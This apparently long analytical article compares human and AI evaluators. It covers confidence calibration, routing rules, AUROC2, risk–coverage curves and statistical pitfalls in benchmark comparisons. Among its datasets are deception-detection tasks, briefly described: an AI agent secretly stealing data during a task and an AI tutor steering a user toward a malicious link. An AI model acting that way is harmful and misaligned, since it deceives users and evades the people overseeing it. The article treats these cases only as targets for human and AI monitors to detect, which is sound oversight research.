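| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 61.6% | 29.7% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88 | 68.2% | 44.3% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 88 | 19.3% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda | Is this AI tutor manipulating the user? | 60 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
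| SHADE-Arena | Is this AI agent secretly doing harm? | 64 | 57.8% | 42.2% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | Is this AI assistant defending false answers? | 60 | 81.7% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| All | | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 77.8% |

### Four routing rules

Xu and colleagues first calibrated both evaluators' confidence to make it comparable. For each evaluator, they fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into the share of answers that were right. The curve can have flat stretches but never falls, so it can create ties between judgments but can't reverse their order.

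They then tried four rules:

- **One threshold.** Use the AI's answer if its confidence reaches the threshold, and the human answer otherwise.
- **Two thresholds.** Use the human answer only if human confidence is above one threshold and AI confidence is below another.
- **Comparison.** Use whichever answer has the higher confidence.
- **One threshold plus comparison.** Use the human answer only if the AI's confidence is below the threshold and no higher than the human confidence.

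The last three use human confidence, which Jain and colleagues had collected but not analyzed. The researchers tested the pure comparison rule only on a smaller set of items where the AI was unsure, and the other three on all 952 items.

### Four more right answers

The 0.4-point gain amounts to four items. Three were in FACTS Search and one was in GPQA Diamond, where the interface always listed the right answer first. On the other six datasets, the combination was exactly as accurate as the AI.

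Four items are too few to show that routing helped. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of this size, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive at the usual significance level if routing did nothing. They had planned for a gain of 1.6 points, as in the fact-checking study, and calculated that they would need about 1,500 items to detect it.

As of December 2026, there are much stronger models than GPT-5-mini, so these accuracy figures are out of date. A stronger model would leave fewer errors for people to correct, but its errors might also overlap less with theirs. So the reasons the gain was small are more useful than its size.

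### How much perfect routing could add

Perfect routing fails only on items that both evaluators get wrong, so its accuracy depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 items right and a person gets 70 right:

- If all 20 of the AI's errors are among the person's 30, perfect routing gets 80 items right, no more than the AI alone.
- If the errors are unrelated, the expected overlap is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 items, and perfect routing gets 94 right.
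- If the errors never coincide, it gets all 100 right.

The risk–coverage and type-2 ROC curves don't narrow this range. If we shuffled the person's 100 results among the items, keeping each confidence rating with its right or wrong verdict, both of the person's curves would stay the same, but the number of errors shared with the AI could fall from 20 to zero.

For the 952 test items, the overlap was large:

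| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 390 | 85 |
| People wrong | 266 | 211 |

People could improve on the AI only on the 85 items in the top right cell, or 8.9% of the total. If people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, there would have been about 148 such items. Roughly half of the shortfall comes from datasets that are hard for both, such as Humanity's Last Exam, and the rest from individual questions within a dataset that are hard for both.

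Even 8.9% overstates what people knew that the AI didn't, because perfect routing also takes advantage of lucky guesses. The clearest example is SHADE-Arena, which has the most room for improvement, 21.9 points. Xu and colleagues see a great opportunity in the 60% of its items on which people and the AI disagreed. The AI got 27 of the 64 transcripts wrong. People were right on 14 of those, but a coin toss would have been right on 13 or 14, because the question has only two possible answers.

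### The items that confidence picked out

The gain was also small because the two-threshold rule, which relied on confidence, sent only nine of the 85 items to people. Since the net gain was four, the rule must also have replaced five right AI answers with wrong human ones.

The AI's average confidence in each group of items explains much of this:

| Who was right | Average AI confidence |
|---|---|
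| Both | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 0.77 |
| Only people | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.52 |

The AI was less confident when it was wrong. But it was least confident on items that people also got wrong, so routing those items to people can't help. If the threshold is low enough to keep most of the AI's correct answers, the items routed to people are mainly these.

Better threshold selection would not have changed much. Xu and colleagues tried every possible threshold for AI confidence on the test items themselves, and the best one reached 69.5%, six items more than the AI alone.

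They report an AUROC2 of 0.81 for the AI's calibrated confidence on 191 items where it was relatively unsure. These items came from all eight datasets, and pooling can inflate AUROC2, so the figure may overstate how useful the confidence is for routing. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and reports 90% confidence on every easy question and 10% on every hard one. Its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group, so its AUROC2 is 0.5 in each. Pooling equal numbers of easy and hard questions raises it to 0.90, because the confidence does separate the two groups.

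The paper gives no AUROC2 for people, but its Brier scores allow a rough comparison. People were right on about half the items, so reporting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Their stated confidence scored slightly worse, at 0.253. After calibration, it scored 0.222, about 11% below the variance of their outcomes. The AI's calibrated score was 0.174, about 19% below the variance of its own outcomes. Human confidence therefore distinguished right from wrong answers, though less well than the AI's.

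### The items the AI was least sure about

Xu and colleagues also looked separately at the items with the lowest AI confidence in each dataset, 122 of which were in the test set. The AI got 37.7% of these 122 right. The human majority got 35.2%, much closer to the AI than individual people had been. Using the human majority's answers for all 122 items would still have produced three fewer right answers than using the AI's.

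Perfect routing would have reached 53.3%. These figures imply that only the people were right on 19 items, only the AI on 22, and neither on 57. The two were almost equally accurate, and each could have corrected many of the other's mistakes. But these items had already been selected for low AI confidence, so choosing whose answer to use on each one required some other signal. The best threshold rule, which combined a threshold with a comparison of confidence, got 41.8% right. This was five more items than the AI got right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

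### When confidence carries no signal

On the three deception datasets, the AI's confidence seemed to carry no information about its mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested 39 ways of calculating or recalibrating that confidence on 306 transcripts, and AUROC2 was about 0.50 for all of them. Calibration can't fix this, because the confidence scores ranked correct judgments against incorrect ones no better than chance.

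The gold labels may be part of the problem. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has an assigned task and a harmful side task. The researchers labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed both, and non-deceptive if it completed only the assigned task. A rater who noticed a failed attempt at harm would therefore be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used the same dataset, found a transcript labelled non-deceptive that contained the data theft the AI had described.

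Pooling may also have hidden some signal. Xu and colleagues say that accuracy on SHADE-Arena rose with confidence, so AUROC2 on that dataset alone was probably above 0.50.

Later work suggests that some errors on these transcripts can be predicted even when ordinary confidence measures don't flag them. Shi and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer questions from seven of Xu's datasets, five times each. On 62% of the SHADE-Arena items, all five answers were the same, so agreement could not separate right answers from wrong ones on those items. The researchers then trained a program to predict from the model's reasoning whether its answer was right. Averaged over SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, AUROC2 was 0.73 for this program and 0.62 for agreement.

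The rule for deferring to people also requires predicting whether they will be right. A similar program trained to do this reached an area under the ROC curve of only 0.61 across five datasets, where 0.5 is chance.

### Using the subject matter instead

Routing could depend on the type of problem as well as on confidence. In Hidden Agenda, Xu and colleagues noticed that people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI caught more technical threats, such as suspicious links, that people missed. In FACTS Search, people corrected the AI on questions that one search could answer, while the AI did better on questions that required connecting several facts.

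Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions for a language model, which read each question and chose whether a person or an AI should answer it. They tested this router on eight datasets, mostly different from Xu's. On average, it was 1.1 points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did significantly better than the AI on one dataset and significantly worse on two. Patterns found by reading a few dozen disagreements may be specific to those questions or due to chance.

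### Newer models and more items

Shi and colleagues also repeated the main comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 3,957 items related to AI safety. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

Their results also show that two raters with similar accuracy can differ in how much they add to a third. On the test items, Gemini and the human majority were almost equally accurate, at 64.9% and 64.6%. Perfect routing would have reached 74.9% between Sonnet and Gemini and 79.1% between Sonnet and people, because Sonnet shared more of its mistakes with Gemini than with people.

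Actual routing again achieved little of this potential gain. Choosing the answer with more agreement, among five AI answers or three people, raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. This gain was statistically significant with 3,163 test items, but it was only about 7% of what perfect routing would have added. The researchers also tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they used the test items to pick the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better evaluator.

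People's confidence was again a weaker signal of correctness than the models' confidence. Agreement among the human raters had an AUROC2 of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's.

Giving people AI help can increase the overlap between their errors and the AI's. In one experiment, Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini alone got wrong. As a result, the calculated maximum accuracy from routing each question to whichever rater was right, human or Gemini, fell from 76.6% to about 71.4%. The study's records don't establish that the researchers assigned raters to the assisted group at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these changes.

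### Letting people or the AI decide what to hand over

In all these experiments, a rule determined which finished answer to use. In practice, a person often decides which items to hand to an AI. Fügener and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who made this choice did poorly because they misjudged their own ability.

Calibration matters much more in this arrangement. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on every kind of item. A person should then keep only the items they have more than an 80% chance of getting right. Someone who overestimates their chances by 15 points will keep everything above 65%, including items on which the AI would do better. This happens even if their confidence ranks the items perfectly, because nobody corrects their estimates before they decide. Xu avoided this problem by calibrating human confidence before applying the routing rules.

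In an MIT Sloan article, the researcher Malone suggests that when people are better than an AI at a task, they are probably also better at knowing which of the two to trust. This fits the general link between type-1 and type-2 performance. It would also imply that people delegate poorly on the tasks where they most need help.

An AI can also delegate badly. In another of Xu's experiments, GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into subtasks, asked people to answer those on which its confidence was below 0.8, and combined the results into a final answer. This helped with factual questions that required several separate searches. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for unassisted people and 30% for the AI. But the final answer was wrong on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks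 about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so high confidence on the subtasks was no evidence that it could detect the deception.

### Calling a second person when the first disagrees with the AI

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a procedure for yes-or-no decisions that uses disagreement, rather than confidence ratings, to trigger a further check. A person and a machine judge each item independently. Their answer is final if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides.

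Let h be the accuracy of each person and m the accuracy of the machine. If all errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the machine are both right, the first person is right and the machine is wrong, and the reverse. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right.

The result differs from the machine's answer only when both people disagree with the machine, so the gain over the machine alone is

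h²(1 − m) − (1 − h)²m

If each person is right on 70% of items and the machine on 80%, the two people correct the machine on 9.8% of items and wrongly overrule it on 7.2%. Accuracy rises to 82.6%, compared with 78.4% for a majority of three people. The procedure needs an average of 1.38 human judgments per item, while the majority needs 2.42 if the third person votes only to break ties. With people this accurate, the procedure is more accurate than the machine alone if the machine's accuracy is below about 84%.

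The two people's mistakes must be independent. If they always made the same mistakes, the second would always side with the first, and accuracy would fall to 70%, well below the machine's.

Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on all six. In five of the datasets, people's decisions were more closely related to each other's than to the machine's, so the second person was often a poor check on the first.

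The procedure also requires at least one human judgment on every item, whereas the confidence threshold in the fact-checking study left about 85% of sentences to the AI. The procedure makes more sense where a person has to approve every decision anyway, because the realistic alternative there is a group of people, not the AI alone.

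## What it takes to compare human and AI evaluators fairly

The gains from acting on confidence range from about 30 percentage points in the memory experiments to less than half a point on the eight sets of harder tasks. The table shows results from each case. Coverage and risk are for the first evaluator named in each row.

| Task | Evaluators and items | Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Coverage, risk | Gain in points |
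|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test (recall) | Students, 60 questions | Stated probability | 46.7% | At most about 0.94 | 50%, 24% | 30, withholding |
| Image classification | One classifier, 10,000 images | Highest class probability | 92.9% | 0.92 | 80%, 1.2% | 5.9, withholding |
| Trivia | Llama-3-Base, 5,000 questions | Token probabilities | 47.8% | 0.85 | 50%, 26% | 26.2, withholding |
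| Trivia | Gemma-2, 5,000 questions | Token probabilities | 62.7% | 0.76 | 50%, 20% | 17.4, withholding |
| Judging pairs of answers | JEV, then GPT-6 Astra, 1,610 pairs | JEV's verdict probability | 90.9%, 92.5% | Not reported | 68.5%, 2% | 0.9, routing |
| Fact-checking | AI, human majority, 1,918 sentences | Agreement among AI runs | 87.7%, 80.6% | Not reported | 85%, 7.7% | 1.6, routing |
| Eight harder tasks | GPT-5-mini, human majority, 952 items | Stated confidence | 68.9%, 49.9% | AI 0.81, on 191 low-confidence items | 87%, 27% | 0.4, routing |
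| AI safety tasks | Sonnet 4.6, human majority, 3,163 items | Agreement among answers | 67.0%, 64.6% | AI 0.73 (stated confidence), people 0.64 | Not reported | 0.9, routing |

The image-classification row comes from *ShiftGuard*, which gives AUROC2 and the risk at several coverages for the same classifier. For the eight harder tasks, coverage and risk are calculated as if the 122 test items with the lowest AI confidence in their datasets were withheld.

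### Why the gains differ so much

Withholding produces the largest gains, but it raises accuracy by leaving items unanswered, whereas routing has to produce an answer to every item. If the fact-checking AI had withheld its verdicts on the 280 doubtful sentences, its accuracy would have risen by 4.6 points instead of 1.6, but nobody would have checked those sentences.

The gain from withholding answers also depends on how many mistakes there are to remove. The image classifier's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than either language model's, but its error rate was only 7.1%. Keeping the most confident half of its answers lowers that rate by 6.9 points, which is nearly all of it.

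Gains from routing depend on what the second evaluator gets right, and partly on how researchers chose the items. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI clearly outperformed laypeople. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected a test of spotting backdoors in code because the model got 95.8% right. People scored 19 points lower than the AI in Xu's study and 2.4 points lower in Shi's. The selection rules probably explain part of that difference, so neither figure shows how people and AI compare in general.

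### Putting both evaluators on the same curves

A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose the items without favoring either evaluator, and score both against the same gold labels.
2. Have each evaluator answer every item, guessing if necessary.
3. Record confidence with each answer, before either evaluator sees anything from the other.
4. Apply thresholds afterwards, treating tied confidence the same way for both.
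5. Resample the items to see how much of the difference could be chance.

Two evaluators can receive the same items and still do different tasks. In CulturalBench, one of Shi's datasets, evaluators judge whether each of four answers to a question about a culture is true. Several can be true, but 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true answer. In cases where either people or Sonnet, but not both, were right, people were right in 96 of 119 when Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, and Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 when it marked exactly one. People may have assumed that each question had one right answer. If so, telling Sonnet to pick one might have produced much of the improvement that came from adding human ratings.

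Human and AI evaluators may also have different access to information. The models in Shi's study could search the web on CulturalBench and on the factual questions in FACTS, but nobody recorded whether the human raters did. If only one side can look things up, the comparison measures access to search as well as judgment.

Scoring software can also treat evaluators differently. At first, Shi's program accepted CulturalBench answers only in one strict format. It silently dropped 25.8% of the ratings from unassisted people but 0.08% of those from people who reviewed subtasks that Gemini had filled in. The assisted interface controlled the format, so almost all of its ratings were accepted. This difference in dropped ratings accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the assistance on that dataset. A more flexible program recovered 1,376 of 11,043 ratings.

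### An answer to every item

Jain and colleagues scored withheld judgments ("can't confidently assess") as wrong answers. With two possible verdicts, even a blind guess is right about half the time, so if raters had chosen this option on 6% of sentences, their measured accuracy would have been about 3 points too low.

The option also loses information that the curves need. A rater who can't assess a sentence has identified one of the first judgments to withhold. If the rater must still give a verdict and can mark it with the lowest confidence, the judgment goes at the bottom of the ranking and the analyst can check whether the doubt was justified. Koriat and Goldsmith's first pass, in which students had to answer every question, served the same purpose.

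AI models also leave items unanswered. When Shi and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on Xu's questions, it gave no final answer to 13% of one set of reasoning puzzles, and they excluded unanswered items from their analysis of its confidence. If the missing items are unusually hard, excluding them makes the model look better than it is. An analyst who compares the model's curve with a human one must at least drop the same items from both, or count the missing answers as wrong and assign them the lowest confidence.

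### Confidence before contact

When people report their confidence after seeing the AI's work, it partly measures their trust in the AI. In Shi's study, raters who reviewed Gemini's subtasks reported higher confidence than unassisted raters, so a rule that compared confidence chose their answers more often. The resulting combination was 0.5 points less accurate than one with unassisted raters, though the 95% interval runs from 1.7 points worse to 0.6 points better.

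Seeing an AI's answers also changes the answers people give. Other raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, their majority answer was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unassisted people. A joint table based on the assisted answers would therefore understate how often independent human judgment can correct Sonnet.

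To study assistance, an experimenter can first record a human evaluator's independent answer and rating, then show the AI's work and ask for both again. The human curve should use the first set of responses, and comparing the second set with the first shows what the assistance changed.

### Ties

Confidence scales often have far more values than evaluators use. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from three datasets. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78.2–92.1% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions, so any threshold that keeps some of its answers keeps at least 68.4% of them. About 21% of the answers it rated 100 were wrong.

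Those figures are also hard to reconcile with the AUROC2 of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for the same model. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and on 78% of all answers, so the top rating hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. If all the questions formed one pool, AUROC2 would be below 0.6 even if Gemini ranked the remaining answers perfectly. Averaging over datasets may explain some of the gap.

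Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20, which gave every model a higher M-ratio (LLaMA-4-Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89). But they calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the same circularity that led Cacioli to abandon the M-ratio for open-ended questions. Comparing risk at the same coverage on both scales would be better evidence.

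Whatever scale an evaluator uses, the analyst has to decide what to do with ties. Suppose a model answers ten questions and uses three confidence levels:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 95 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 |

A program that sorts the answers by confidence must put tied answers in some order. For the same answers and ratings, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is 0.128 if the right answers come first within each confidence level and 0.379 if the wrong answers come first.

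*ShiftGuard* avoids this by using the expected risk when tied answers are in random order. Suppose k answers rank above the tied group and e of them are wrong. The group itself contains t answers, w of them wrong. If the evaluator keeps m answers from the group, then

expected risk = (e + m × w/t) / (k + m)

To keep six answers, the model in the example needs all five rated 100 and one of the three rated 95. On average, that sixth answer adds a third of a mistake, so the expected risk is (1 + 1/3)/6, or 0.222. The whole curve is:

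| Answers kept | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.238 | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0.300 |

Averaging over all ten gives an AURC of 0.229. AUROC2 conventionally counts a pair of one right and one wrong answer as half when their confidence is tied. The right answer has higher confidence in 10 of the 21 pairs and ties in 7, so AUROC2 is 13.5/21, or 0.64.

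Putting tied answers in random order is a convention for drawing the curve between thresholds. A user who doesn't want to choose among tied answers at random has to keep exactly five, eight or ten answers, so it helps to mark those points on the plot.

Ties also affect routing. Shi's rule used the answer with more agreement and gave ties to the AI. On tasks that asked whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction, Sonnet's answers were often unanimous and wrong while all three people were right. The tie rule blocked 39 human corrections of Sonnet and 18 of Gemini. Giving ties to people would have allowed those corrections but could also have replaced correct AI answers elsewhere.

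### One rater or several

A majority vote is a different evaluator from a single rater, with a different accuracy and therefore a different curve. The table compares the two on four sets of items.

| Items | Single rater | Human majority | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 75.1% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Xu's eight datasets | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| CulturalBench | 60.2% | 71.0% | 67.0% (Gemini) |
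| SHADE-Arena, in Xu's study | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

On CulturalBench, the majority vote of three people is more accurate than Gemini, but the average individual rater is less accurate. Reporting only that "humans" were more accurate omits whether the human score came from individuals or a majority vote, and the result depends on that.

If three raters each have an accuracy of h on a two-choice question and their errors are independent, their majority has an accuracy of

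3h² − 2h³

If three independent raters are each right with probability h, their majority vote is right with probability 0.84 when h = 0.75, but only 0.41 when h = 0.44. Voting lowers accuracy in the second case because it amplifies whichever answer most raters favor. This fits the fall in accuracy on SHADE-Arena, where the average rater did worse than a coin toss. Real raters also make some of the same mistakes. Five independent raters with an accuracy of 75% would reach about 90% by majority vote, but the fact-checking majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings, reached only 80.6%.

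The number of raters must therefore be the same in every condition. Shi and colleagues found that the unassisted group on FACTS had an average of 7.26 answers per question because older ratings were included, while the assisted groups had about 3.15. Votes with more answers were more accurate, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance until they removed the older ratings.

The AI results, like the human majority, are votes over several answers. Comparing the two makes sense if those are the systems a user would run. Comparing one person with one AI answer would require the accuracy and confidence of single AI runs.

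A group also needs a rule for turning several ratings into one confidence score. Xu and colleagues averaged the confidence of the raters who had voted with the majority. If two raters answer "yes" with a confidence of 90 and a third answers "no" with 100, the group's confidence is 90. If all three answer "yes" with 80, it is 80, so the unanimous group ranks below the divided one. Vote share would reverse that order, but with three raters and two possible answers it can take only two values. Combining vote share with stated confidence might give a better ranking, but evaluators should choose the formula on separate items.

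### Raters who use the scale differently

Most studies collect too few answers per person to draw individual curves. Xu's participants, for example, answered an average of 18 questions each. Pooling everyone's ratings into one ranking provides more data for a curve, but it can make self-knowledge look worse than it is. Suppose two raters each get eight verdicts right and two wrong. One rates every right verdict 90 and every wrong one 70. The other is more cautious and uses 60 and 40. Each has an AUROC2 of 1, but the pooled AUROC2 is 0.75 because the bolder rater's mistakes rank above all the cautious rater's right verdicts.

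Pooling raters can also inflate AUROC2, just as pooling easy and hard questions does. If one rater gets nine of ten verdicts right and gives all ten a confidence of 90, and another gets five of ten right and gives all ten a confidence of 60, each has an AUROC2 of 0.5, but the pooled figure is 0.74.

Xu and colleagues calibrated individual ratings with a single curve for everyone. Such a curve can't move one person's 60 above another's 70, so it doesn't correct for differences between raters. A better measure of self-knowledge compares confidence in right and wrong verdicts only within pairs from the same person, then combines the pairs from all raters. It equals 1 in the cautious-rater example and 0.5 in the other.

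The pooled curve is still useful when a platform sends each item to whichever rater is available and applies one confidence threshold to everyone, because the pooled ranking then determines the platform's error rate.

### An interval on the difference

A small difference between two evaluators may depend on which items happened to be in the test. Resampling the items estimates how much the difference would vary from one set of items to another. The analyst draws items at random with replacement to make a new sample of the same size, keeps both evaluators' verdicts and confidence for each item drawn, and recalculates the difference in AUROC2 or in risk at a fixed coverage. After a few thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of these differences is a 95% confidence interval.

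*ShiftGuard* resampled its 10,000 test images 2,000 times. Using the entropy of the classifier's probabilities instead of the highest probability raised AUROC2 by 0.0003, with an interval from −0.00002 to 0.0007, so the test didn't establish which was better. Adding a third signal, based on how far an image lay from typical examples of its class, to a score that combined entropy and highest probability lowered AUROC2 by 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049. That loss was clearly too large to be an accident of the test images, but the resampling doesn't show whether it would recur if someone trained the classifier again.

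Each resample must contain the same items for both evaluators. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and much of that shared variation cancels in the difference. In Shi's study, the combination is 0.9 points more accurate than Sonnet, and the interval for the paired difference excludes zero, even though each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The difference has a smaller margin because the combination gives Sonnet's own answer on most items.

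Human raters are a sample too. Only 11 people gave all the unassisted ratings for the 640 household-robot tasks, an average of about 175 each. One careless participant could noticeably change the result, and resampling only the items would not reveal this. Shi and colleagues therefore also resampled items and participants together. On a 58-item test of when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, the human majority and the average rater both scored 37.9%. The interval for the majority was 26–50% when only items were resampled, and the interval for the average rater was 24–55% when participants were resampled as well.

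Some items are also related to each other. Shi's 800 pairs of chatbot replies came from only 172 groups of related conversations, so treating the pairs as independent would probably make a confidence interval too narrow. Resampling whole groups avoids this. If the analyst chose a confidence threshold on the same data, each resample should repeat that choice.

### Which output to use

AUROC2 is the measure to use for comparing how well evaluators' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, though it also varies with how hard each evaluator found the items. The risk–coverage curve is better for choosing an evaluator that will work alone and may withhold some judgments. Deciding which evaluator should judge each item requires a table that cross-tabulates both evaluators' right and wrong answers.

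Shi's results show why one measure can't replace another. Gemini and the human majority were almost equally accurate, but Gemini had a slightly higher AUROC2, which is a slight reason to prefer it as a single evaluator that can withhold its least certain answers. People were more useful than Gemini as partners for Sonnet because they shared fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

Choosing a routing rule also requires splitting the joint table by confidence and type of item. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. On CulturalBench, only the people were right in 33 of these cases and only Sonnet in 17. On a set of reasoning questions, only the people were right in 11 and only Sonnet in 17. Low agreement was therefore a reason to use the human answer on CulturalBench but Sonnet's on the reasoning questions.

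### A leaderboard of human, AI and combined judges

In 2026, Jain and other former Google DeepMind researchers set up Sampura Research, a nonprofit, with an initial $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving. They plan to spend its first six months building better judges of AI behavior. A judge can be a person, an AI or a combination of the two, and they intend to maintain a leaderboard that ranks all three. Their method is to repeatedly change the judges and keep the changes that improve the judges' scores.

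One reader of the plan asked where the gold labels would come from. A test that exposes the weaknesses of the best AI systems seems to require a lot of human labor, and reasonable people disagree about some of the proposed subjects, such as cultural bias and emotional dependence on AI companions. A low score on such items may mean only that the judge disagrees with the people who wrote the labels. The same reader asked how Sampura would keep the leaderboard from rewarding the wrong thing, since researchers who repeatedly optimize against a fixed measure can exploit its flaws.

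The reader also questioned whether the work would favor safety. Sampura wants its methods to work on tests of general ability too, and methods that improve judging on all kinds of tests could speed up AI development as much as they improve oversight.

Shi and colleagues, several of whom work at Sampura, have published an early leaderboard of this kind. It lists accuracy for two AI models, people with and without assistance, and combinations of people and models, with separate tables for majority votes and individual raters. It does not give coverage and selective risk, so a user who wants to withhold some judgments can't use it to choose a judge.

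Label errors are a more serious problem. The researchers allowed up to one in ten of a dataset's gold labels to be wrong, while the largest overall gain from routing to unassisted people was about one item in 100. Errors that affect people and AI equally would mostly cancel, but labels that systematically favor one side could create or hide a gain of that size. Outsiders can't easily check for this because the researchers have kept the human ratings private to protect the raters' anonymity.
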